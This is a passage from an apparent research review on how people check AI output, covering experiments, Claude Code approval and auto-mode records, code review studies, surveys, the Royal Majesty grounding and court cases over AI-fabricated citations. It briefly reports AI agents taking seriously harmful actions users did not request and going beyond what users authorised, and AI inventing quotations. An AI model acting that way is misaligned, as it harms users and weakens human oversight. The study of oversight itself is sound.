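The developers had the whole program, a way to run it and a set of tests. A full check would have meant testing each of ChatGPT's points and searching the rest of the code for anything it had missed. Focusing on the code an AI flags makes omission errors more likely, but developers with ChatGPT's review found about as many serious problems as manual reviewers did, and more minor ones. Even the complete review saved them no time, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

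Developers can also spend longer reviewing code they think an AI wrote. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 software practitioners reviewed code written by people, some of it falsely labelled as generated by a language model. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% when it was more complex. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, did not change. The code contained planted faults, but the researchers did not measure how many the participants found, so the extra time may not have helped them find any more.

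An AI label can also put people off good code. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, had 111 master's students and 14 professionals choose between two fixes for a security flaw. They then falsely told participants that a person had written one and an AI the other. Participants tended to switch away from the fix labeled as AI-written, although language models had written both. Most ignored the label, but some admitted that it had influenced them.

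Both fixes passed the relevant tests, so participants had to read the code to choose well, and they couldn't run it. Either fix might have been better, so switching wasn't necessarily a mistake. Only 14 participants were professionals, so the experiment provides more evidence about students than about professionals.

This suspicion is the opposite of what optimists about newer systems would expect, but it may not last through a long session. Someone reviewing four short files for a researcher has more reason to be careful than someone answering their sixtieth permission prompt, as some testers in Anthropic's study did.

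### Why expertise gives mixed results

Skill helps a reviewer detect an error once they look closely, but it may also make them quicker to accept output that looks familiar. For example, an expert who closely examines 40% of an AI's outputs and catches 90% of the errors in them would catch 36% of all the errors. A novice who examines 80% and catches 50% would catch 40%. This explanation is possible but not established, because the experiments above did not measure the two effects separately.

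*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) found that medical students who had not yet started clinical training benefited most from AI where their own diagnoses were weakest. But they did not appear to reliably tell whether the AI's influence was helpful or harmful.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians tended to use an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople were more likely to adopt it as their own. But even physicians deferred more to the AI when its suggestion came first. This might be one reason wrong suggestions did so much damage in the mammography experiment, where the radiologists didn't have to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Physicians in the dermatology experiment did have to, and they kept about two-thirds of their right answers when the AI was wrong.

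Years of experience may also be a poor measure of whether someone knows enough to check AI output. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh and observed 14 at work. How well developers understood AI-assisted code depended on whether they had written it or shared their team's conventions, not on seniority. A senior developer who is new to a project may therefore miss an error that a junior colleague would spot.

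### Error rates and causes

The AI's error rate differed between these experiments. It was wrong in 30% of the main mammography cases and in half of the cases given to physicians in the flawed-advice group. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which followed up Qazi and colleagues' experiment by testing a remedy, also put errors in half of its cases.

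The dermatology AI made its own mistakes, in about 12.5% of cases, which is probably closer to ordinary use, but the rate depends heavily on the model and the question. With GPT-5, a stronger model from 2025, the same system was wrong on 7% of a larger set of exam questions but on almost 20% of open-ended questions from recent case reports. Physicians using a more accurate model might reasonably catch a smaller share of its errors.

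*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign that physicians copied the AI. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. The researchers call this compelling evidence against direct adoption. It is weaker evidence about checking, because physicians who accepted a correct assessment without checking it might have written the same notes as those who worked it out themselves.

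None of these experiments shows which bias, if any, made professionals accept wrong advice. They did not compare the same AI under "new" and "old" labels, so optimism about newer systems remains untested. They also did not separate status-quo bias from other reasons for keeping an AI's suggestion, such as trust or saving effort. Hindsight bias seems unlikely among the dermatology physicians, who had recorded their own answers moments earlier. It is more plausible among the pathologists, who had two weeks to forget their first estimates, but the researchers did not ask them to recall them.

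## Records of how people use deployed AI tools

People in experiments know they are being watched and often have nothing of their own at stake. Records of ordinary use avoid both problems, but they rarely show whether the AI's output was right. For example, a record can show that someone approved a command but not whether they should have. Anthropic has published most of the records relevant to checking. Independent researchers have studied public code review records and disagree about whether people are checking AI-written code less over time.

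### Questions about finished work

For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) had a language model look for 11 behaviours in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. The behaviours included specifying a format, checking facts and asking Claude to explain its reasoning. The language model recorded whether each behaviour appeared in a conversation, not how often.

In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced a finished item such as code, a document or an interactive tool. Users gave fuller instructions in these cases. For example, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

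Chance is unlikely to explain these differences, because the standard error for samples of this size is at most about 1.5 points. A lack of back-and-forth doesn't explain them either. Users who refined Claude's work over several messages were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning, and such refining was more common when Claude produced a finished item.

Anthropic suggests three explanations, only the first of which involves a bias. Users may assume that work is finished because it looks finished. They may be doing tasks where accuracy matters less than appearance or function, such as designing an app's interface. Or they may check the work outside the conversation, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague.

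Records of programming sessions make the third explanation plausible for code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In sessions with Claude Code, users responded to about 46% of prompts with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. Someone who reports a crash has usually checked the program by running it, but may not have questioned the AI's reasoning. The explanation is weaker for documents because people can't run them to find mistakes.

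### Clicks on search results

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports, from Pew's browsing records, that people clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with a summary and 16% without. The differences remained after the researchers allowed for the type of query and each person's habits.

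The drop from 15% to 8% doesn't directly measure a drop in checking, because people often click an ordinary result to get an answer in the first place. A traveller who sees no AI summary may have to open the consulate's website to learn the passport rule. The 1% of visits in which people clicked a source inside the summary is a closer measure of checking, but it leaves out anyone who checked the summary by opening an ordinary result. The researchers identified which searches produced summaries by repeating them in April, so some people may have seen a different page in March.

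### Approval rates for commands and plans

In its August 2026 article on Claude Code, Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people are approving commands reflexively. Its earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a 93% approval rate and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

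A high approval rate does not by itself show bias, because most requests may be safe. If 10 of 1,000 commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 990, or 99%. A reviewer who approves 97% has refused 30 commands, which could include all 10 of the dangerous ones or none. The approval rate proves that a reviewer approved dangerous commands only when dangerous commands outnumber refusals. If 50 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused 30 must have approved at least 20 dangerous ones.

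Automated reviewers give a rough idea of how many requests deserve refusal. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the AI reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, approves about 99% of the requests that would otherwise go to a person. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the AI reviewer in Cursor, another coding tool, blocks around 4% of the actions it examines.

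These automated reviewers don't get bored, so a 97% approval rate isn't in itself a sign of inattention. They still make mistakes, and Anthropic's own reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. The products also differ in which actions they send for review. The experiment in which most of 1,053 testers approved a planted dangerous command is better evidence of inattention, because the right answer was known.

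People may also reject plans more often because they have stronger opinions about them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimates that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A user who rejects a plan may want something else, but few people care which command Claude uses to list their files. The 39% rejection rate for plans is still evidence against general deference to the AI, because someone who assumed that Claude knew best would approve its plans too.

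The refusal rate more than halved as approvals rose from 93% to 97%. Either habit or a better model could explain this. The two figures may not cover the same users or the same kinds of prompt.

### Standing permissions

Many users avoid most permission prompts by giving permission in advance. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a prompt, and that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were broad. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any command, and that another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost the same thing. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

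The same thing happens inside OpenAI, where Trębacz and colleagues found that "a sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with "python".

A standing permission can be a sensible way to save time on a harmless command, such as listing files. A rule that allows every Python program is harder to justify, because one could delete files or upload them to a public website. The user accepts the risk once and may never think about it again, even after switching to a different model. That could be status-quo bias, but the figures don't show how often people reconsider their rules.

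The 97% approval rate might be higher if everyone were asked about every command. People who use standing permissions to allow most commands in advance see few prompts, so a disproportionate share of the prompts goes to people who still want to be asked.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most prompts, the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Users who had set their own default kept it. The change could provide evidence of status-quo bias if Anthropic published how many people chose auto mode before it became the default and how many kept it afterward. Some of the difference would have other causes, since Anthropic also recommended auto mode and stopped charging these users for the automated check.

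### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared harm in the two modes, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

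These are percentages of flagged sessions only. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 63 of which involve serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates will be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes are equally safe. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to report the number of flagged sessions and the total number of sessions in each mode.

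People also choose which mode to use. Anthropic recommends that users personally review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, mistakes in manual sessions will do more damage because those sessions involve higher-stakes work.

### From approving steps to interrupting them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work Claude does between one message from the user and the next stop.)

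Experienced users review fewer actions before they happen. This could be read as an erosion of checking, since an interruption can come too late to prevent damage. Anthropic favours the view that people move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary, which can be a good use of attention when mistakes are easy to undo. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible, but for those, approval beforehand is much more useful than an interruption.

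The increase in interruptions is some evidence that people don't simply stop paying attention, but not every interruption is a check. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some happened because users already had all the help they needed.

Part of the increase may also come from the switch to full automatic approval, because someone who approves every step can stop Claude without interrupting, by refusing a request. For this alone to explain the rise from 5% to 9%, people would have to interrupt about 21% of turns in sessions with full automatic approval and only 1% in other sessions. That gap seems too wide, so experienced users probably have other reasons to interrupt. Anthropic suggests they may be attempting harder tasks.

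The shift towards automatic approval may have other causes. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some people may have wanted automatic approval from the start but taken a while to set it up. The most experienced users may also have differed from everyone else from the beginning. The study, which appeared in February 2026, covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day.

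If people have only changed how they supervise Claude, rather than checking less, they should catch about as many of its mistakes as before. Anthropic has not measured this for its customers. Among its own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Intervening less was probably reasonable if Claude needed less help, but a classifier judged whether tasks succeeded, and it could have missed the same mistakes as the staff.

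Baumann and colleagues have a partial measure of mistakes. In 41% of their sessions, the AI wrote more than 99% of the code the user kept, a practice known as vibe coding. These users pushed back about as often as users who wrote code with the AI. Yet an automated scanner found that their code introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for code written jointly. Someone who never reads the code will notice a broken button but not a security flaw. The projects may also have differed, so the lack of reading may not explain the whole gap.

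### Independent records of code review

On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, a proposed change to a project is called a pull request. Other people can comment on it, ask for changes or approve it before it becomes part of the project. AI agents now submit pull requests too, so researchers can study how people review the agents' work without relying on an AI company's data.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents between January and July 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from their earliest tenth of reviews to their latest tenth. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers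 were not just becoming more lenient in general.

The researchers conclude that habituation is the most likely explanation. They argue that reviewers who had sensibly learned to trust the agents would approve more changes but inspect them just as thoroughly, so they would not have commented less. But people usually have less to say about a change they approve. If the agents' code had improved, reviewers would have approved more and commented less even if they read every line. The researchers had no measure of code quality, and they acknowledge that the agents were updated during the period.

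*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same 400 reviewers, also weakens the case for habituation. The comments they still made later on were about as long, as technically specific and as likely to ask for something as their early ones. The reviewers might still have read less of the code.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects accepted had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. Both trends could be real, since more pull requests might get a review while individual reviewers become quicker to approve.

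The results also depend on what counts as independent review. Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent for it. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

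Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, provide another example. They found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, which sounds like widespread neglect. But the picture changes in projects that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests:

| | Written by AI agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
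| Reviewed only by AI | 41% | 35% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 30% | 31% |

People took part in reviewing almost the same share of agent-written and human-written pull requests, but their comments differed. About 26% of human comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix an error, compared with 2% on human-written ones. A missing review doesn't prove that nobody checked the agent's code, because a developer may have read it before submitting it.

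Studies disagree even on how much discussion agent-written pull requests receive. Agarwal and colleagues found less than for human-written ones, while *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. Extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful or that the code was worse.

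### Whether checking changes when a new model arrives

If people are too optimistic about newer systems, they will probably check outputs less as soon as a new model comes out. None of these records includes a direct test of this, but a few contain hints.

In Anthropic's autonomy study, the longest turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth, with no jump when a new model was released. This is weak evidence against a sudden burst of trust. The figures cover only the longest one in a thousand turns, and the researchers averaged them over seven days, which would blur a brief jump. A longer turn also isn't necessarily unsupervised, since the user may be watching.

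Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code at a stable rate over eight months of data from 2026, while Anthropic released several new models. In Yu and colleagues' first study, approval was more closely related to how many reviews a person had done than to the date. This suggests that updates to the agents were not the main cause of the change in approval. However, experience and date are hard to separate because each person's experience grows with time, and half of the reviewers had done no more than about 17 reviews.

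The trend Agarwal and colleagues found is the closest to what optimism might produce. Developers may have trusted coding agents too much when the agents were new, then begun reviewing the agents' work after seeing mistakes. But early users may have tried the agents on small changes that didn't need a review, and projects may have introduced stricter rules.

AI companies could investigate whether a model release makes users check less by comparing approval and interruption rates in the days before and after it, among users who switch to the new model and users who stay with the old one. If checking fell over the following month, users could be responding reasonably to better work. A fall in the first hour would be harder to justify, because they would have seen almost none of the new model's output.

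## Surveys and incident reports

Usage records show what people did with AI tools, but rarely why they did it or whether the output was right. Surveys collect people's reasons, and incident reports reconstruct cases where the output is known to have been wrong. Both depend on people's recollections, and at least one official inquiry found that people had misremembered their own checking.

### What workers say about checking

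Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 knowledge workers for three examples each of using generative AI at work. All of them used it at work at least once a week, and about 72% were under 35. For each example, they answered yes or no to whether they had done any critical thinking. They said yes for 555 of the 936 usable examples (59%).

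They also answered the question "How confident are you in the ability of GenAI to do this task?" on a scale from 1 to 5. The odds of reporting critical thinking were half as high for each extra point of confidence. Someone with a 75% chance of reporting it at one level of confidence would have a 60% chance one point higher and a 43% chance two points higher. By contrast, the odds were about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task without AI, and about 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's output.

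This result is consistent with optimism about AI reducing checking, but also with people being confident in AI on the tasks it does well. Lee and colleagues didn't measure whether the outputs were right, so the survey can't show whether the confidence was excessive. They also didn't ask whether people thought of their tools as new, and they say that their analysis does not establish causation.

Critical thinking also covers more than checking, so a worker's "yes" may not refer to checking the AI's output. In their written answers, 114 of the 319 workers described comparing the output with outside sources and 23 described looking up the sources it cited, but 30 described writing or revising their prompts.

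The reasons people gave for not thinking critically are more informative. 83 people mentioned trusting the AI or relying on it. But 55 said the task was trivial, 44 were short of time, 58 had trouble inspecting the answer, often because they didn't know the subject, and 11 said that checking wasn't their job. One of the 11 wrote marketing copy that another part of the team verified. In the inequality for when a check is worth making, a trivial task has a low L, a shortage of time raises c, and not knowing the subject lowers d. Only trust or reliance is mainly about p, the chance that the output is wrong, which is the term optimism would lead people to underestimate.

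*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, found that 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. The survey covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page puts the number of workers at more than 32,000, of whom 58% intentionally used AI in their jobs.

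The 66% is a share of people, not of outputs, so it could include both someone who occasionally sends an unimportant email without rereading it and someone who never checks a contract. The figure shows that accepting unevaluated output is common, but not how much of it people accept or whether any of it needed evaluating.

Software developers can test what an AI gives them. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed over 1,100 professional developers for its 2026 State of Code report. Although 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, only 48% always verified it before committing it (saving it to the project's recorded history). Okuneva, a marketing manager at Sonar, reports that 61% also agreed that AI often produces code that "looks correct but isn't reliable".

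The survey's headline result is that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI code but only 48% always check it, which suits a company selling automated checks. The gap is less damning than it looks, because a developer who thinks AI code is right 99% of the time doesn't fully trust it, yet may sensibly skip checking a change to a button's colour. "Always" is also a demanding standard. If the other 52% of developers check half of their AI code, and everyone commits the same amount, then 74% of the code gets checked. If they check nine-tenths of it, about 95% does. According to TechRadar's *Devs don't trust AI code*, 59% of developers reported putting moderate or substantial effort into checking.

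### Comparing answers with records

None of these surveys recorded what their respondents did, so their answers can only be compared with records of other people. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 13% said they always check AI output. In Pew's browsing records, people clicked a source inside the AI summary in 1% of visits to search pages that had one, and an ordinary search result in 8%. If 13% of those users had clicked a link to check every summary they saw, and had searched about as often as everyone else, at least 13% of visits would have included a click. The two kinds of click together account for at most about 9%.

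This suggests, but doesn't prove, that some people overstate how much they check. Kelley and colleagues asked about generative AI in general, so people may have been thinking of chatbots rather than search results. Some may also count it as a check when they compare an answer with what they already know, which doesn't involve a click.

For code, the records can't confirm or refute the 48%, because developers can read code before submitting it without leaving any trace.

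### Why people are poor witnesses to their own checking

People can report a decision not to check an AI's output only if they made one. A participant in Lee and colleagues' survey had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional, knew it could do that easily, and "just never thought about it". This person could describe the omission because a researcher asked about that particular task, but most people who never doubt an answer have nothing to remember.

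A failed check is even harder to report. Someone who opens the right page and misreads it will honestly say that they checked.

Critical thinking is also hard to measure by asking people about it. Lee and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes confused putting less effort into a task with putting less effort into thinking critically about it, especially when they were satisfied with the AI's response. In 55% of the examples where the question applied, workers said that evaluating quality took less effort with AI than without it. They may have found evaluation easier or done less of it. Before answering, they had also read examples of critical thinking, such as verifying that code is accurate, which explained the term but also showed them what a conscientious worker would do.

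Hindsight can also change what people remember about their doubts. Suppose an analyst accepts an AI's sales figure without opening the source. If the figure turns out to be right, the analyst may feel that they knew it was right, and later mistake that feeling for the memory of a check. If it turns out to be wrong, they may remember being suspicious from the start. In both cases, they would remember more scrutiny than there was. Ackerman and colleagues found that people misremember how sure they were, which makes this plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it on memories of checking AI output.

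### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

One incident allows a comparison between what people said about their checks and what the evidence showed. On 10 June 1995, the passenger ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board published the official account, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

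The ship steered itself using satellite positions from a GPS receiver. Less than an hour out of Bermuda, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the current position from the last known one using only speed and heading. It chirped for one second and showed two small codes, "SOL" and "DR", on its screen. The autopilot's software did not detect the change, so it no longer corrected for wind and current. The map on the bridge kept showing the ship on course while the wind pushed the ship west.

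The officers had more than a day to find the error, and several ways to do it.

| Available check | Who could have made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the codes on the GPS receiver | All three watch officers | None noticed them, though they knew what the codes meant |
| Comparing GPS with Loran-C, a separate radio-based system | All three watch officers | The second officer did not; the other two said they had |
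| Depth alarm | Any officer on watch | It was set to 0 metres instead of the usual 3, so it could not give a warning |
| Identifying the first buoy by eye | Chief officer | The sun's glare hid it, and he relied on the radar |
| Finding the second buoy | Second officer | He never saw it, but told the captain he had |
| Following up the lookouts' reports | Second officer | He acknowledged reports of red lights and of blue and white water, but did nothing |

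The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 on the day of the accident, and that Loran-C had put the ship about a mile south-east of the GPS position. If the ship had drifted at a steady rate, it would have been about 14 miles west of the GPS position by 17:00. The NTSB found no evidence that the Loran-C was faulty, and concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two systems. The chief officer may have been remembering a comparison from another watch or protecting himself, but a survey would have counted him as someone who checks.

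Two of the ship's safeguards could not have caught the error however carefully anyone used them. The captain required officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the position from the GPS receiver, so the chart always agreed with the map. Much like the inattentive log-keepers Bainbridge had described, they were copying numbers from the same small screen that showed the two codes. The other safeguard, an alarm, sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. After the cable failed, both were dead reckoning from the same speed and heading, so they never differed by that much, and d in the inequality was zero.

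The NTSB suggests that the officers may have thought a second source of position unnecessary because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. This sounds like status-quo bias, or like reasonable learning from a good record. This explanation fits the captain and the chief officer, who had both joined the ship in 1992, better than the second officer, who had joined about six weeks before the accident and said it was not his practice to use Loran-C to verify the GPS. He can't have learned that from years of using this system, though he could have picked it up from colleagues. The officers may also have been optimistic about a newer system. None of them had served on a ship with an integrated bridge system before the Royal Majesty, and their testimony suggested that they considered GPS superior to the other instruments.

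The investigators also drew on laboratory research, citing Parasuraman and colleagues' simulator experiment and work by Mosier and Skitka. Because their explanation partly applies those experiments, it is not independent support for their findings.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause names the officers' over-reliance on automation and the second officer's failure to act, along with the company's failure to train its officers properly and deficiencies in the system's design. The receiver was in a room behind the bridge. It had a switch for a louder alarm, but the installer had never connected one.

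### Invented quotations in court

Lawyers who use AI to draft documents can check a quotation easily and almost conclusively by opening the cited case and looking for the quoted words. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, Elrod (2026) describes a lawyer who apparently didn't do this. The lawyer's reply brief contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact, including a claim that an earlier decision had reversed a penalty it had actually upheld.

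Most of the quotations came with citations of real cases. Elrod notes that false quotations from real cases are now common and are harder to recognise than invented cases. A lawyer who checks only that a case exists would not catch the false quotations. One was supposedly from the opposing side's brief, which the lawyer could have checked without a legal database.

The court asked her whether and how she had verified the brief. She first answered that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, and did not mention AI. When the court asked directly, she admitted using it, but said she had done so only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges searched the databases she named and did not find the quotations. She never described any steps she had taken to verify the brief's factual assertions, so the court concluded that she took none. It fined her $2,500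 for failing to verify the brief and for not being forthcoming.

The ruling is good evidence that the lawyer did not check properly, but it does not establish why. She may never have doubted the text, or may have doubted it and run out of time. The court does not need to decide which, since the duty to check is the same in either case.

Adding people or rules does not guarantee that AI output gets checked. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, three lawyers confirmed that ChatGPT had invented citations in two motions. Legal AI Governance, a website that tracks such cases, reports that one partner had added the citations without verifying them, although the firm's written policy had required approval and independent verification since 2023. The judge disqualified all three lawyers from the case. In a Delaware case, according to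 Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a magistrate judge found three lawyers at fault but fined only two. The third said he had received the filing at the last minute, which left little time to check it.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of these rulings. As of 10 October 2026, it listed 2,184 cases worldwide, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill. The Fifth Circuit had counted 239 in February, but that figure covered only US lawyers, not people representing themselves, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show how fast the problem is growing.

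### A consultancy's corrected report

In October 2025, the consultancy Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The report, a review of the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations, cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version removed these and disclosed that the firm had used a generative AI model. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

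Anyone could have found the errors by looking up the references, including Deloitte's staff before they delivered the report and the department before it published it. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found them when he noticed a book he had never heard of, which was attributed to a colleague and seemed outside her field. He noticed it because he knew the subject. A reader without that knowledge would have had to look up an entry that seemed ordinary.

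This case is less useful evidence about checking than the other two. The refund and the corrections show that a check failed, but not who was supposed to make it or whether anyone tried.

### What incident reports leave out

Incidents reach a court or an inquiry because something went wrong. Charlotin's database includes decisions where a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Charlotin notes that it does not track all use of AI in court filings, and nobody knows that total. If Americans had used AI in 100,000 filings, 1,492 cases would be about 1.5% of them, but only about 0.015% if the total were 10 million.

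The missing cases also distort the apparent connection between skipping a check and causing harm. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 briefs written with AI and don't check 2,000 of them. Of those 2,000, 100 contain an invented citation, and courts notice 50. The lawyers who checked the other 8,000 removed every invented citation before filing. All 50 rulings will describe a lawyer who didn't check, so skipping the check will look very dangerous, though 95% of the unchecked briefs had no invented citations. Skipping it may still have been wrong, since a false citation can do a lot of damage. But the rulings alone aren't enough to estimate the risk, and they omit the errors that checking prevented.

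For the same reason, incidents can't show whether checking is declining. Rulings could increase because lawyers have become more careless, because more lawyers use AI, or because more judges look for invented citations.

### How hindsight makes a missed check look negligent

Courts are supposed to judge a precaution by what people could have known beforehand. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence that closely resembles the inequality for checking. Under this test, a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

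Anyone applying this test after an accident has to estimate a probability while knowing what happened. The traveller rightly skips a $10 check because a 2% chance of a wrong passport rule makes it worth only $8. A judge who knows that the summary was wrong may feel that the risk was obvious and estimate it at 10%. The check then seems worth $40, and skipping it looks negligent.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested hindsight bias in 1995 with a case about flood damage. Three-quarters of the people who judged the risk in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify further precautions by the city. Most of those who were told that the flood had happened judged the city negligent for not taking those precautions.

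The NTSB criticised the chief officer of the Royal Majesty for not confirming the first buoy by eye, which may have been a similarly harsh judgement. A target had appeared on his radar at the time, bearing and distance he expected. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck, and the NTSB accepts that the match was probably a coincidence. Suppose the ship had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being far off course, and a target would appear in the right place 95% of the time if it was on course and 2% of the time if it was not. Seeing the target should then have lowered the chance to about 1 in 47,000. Readers who know the outcome see an officer ignoring a warning, but the target gave him good evidence that the ship was on course.

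This doesn't excuse his failure to compare the GPS with the Loran-C properly. Even a 1 in 47,000 chance of a $7 million accident is an expected loss of about $150, and the comparison would have taken perhaps a minute. The case against the second officer depends even less on hindsight. He failed to find a buoy he was expecting, and his lookouts then reported lights that ships in those lanes don't normally see. Both were reasons to doubt the map at the time.

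Hindsight is also less of a problem in the *Fletcher* ruling, because lawyers must make sure their citations are accurate however unlikely an error seems. A lawyer who files an unchecked quotation has taken the same risk whether or not the quotation turns out to be real. But courts rarely learn about unchecked quotations that were real, so they fine only the lawyers whose quotations were fake.

Investigators could reduce hindsight bias by also examining uneventful cases. If officers on the Royal Majesty's previous voyages, or on similar ships, had also stopped comparing GPS with Loran-C, the omission was ordinary practice and would not explain why this voyage ended on a shoal. The practice might still have been bad, but the remedy would lie more with the company's procedures than with the officers who happened to be on watch when the cable came loose.

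## Trials of ways to increase checking

Different remedies target different terms in the inequality for when a check is worth making. Warnings and experience of failure should raise p, people's estimate of the chance of a mistake. Having people answer first, or think of reasons the AI could be wrong, should make mistakes easier to notice. Accountability increases the reviewer's share of the loss L, and changing the default can lower c, the time and effort of checking.

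Researchers have tried most of these. The results are mixed, and most trials counted the wrong answers people accepted, not the checks they made.

### Warning people that the AI can be wrong

The simplest remedy is a written warning on the screen. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which people looked at pictures of tissue and decided whether each showed an invented disease. The answer depended on whether most cells were dark or light, so people could check the AI by looking. A simulated AI labelled 60 pictures and got ten wrong, all ten of which had the same mix of colours.

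The first experiment divided 175 students into three groups. Students who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong went along with its wrong labels 13% of the time, compared with 20% for those who read that 80% were correct and 29% for those who read nothing about its accuracy. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy, but the difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant.

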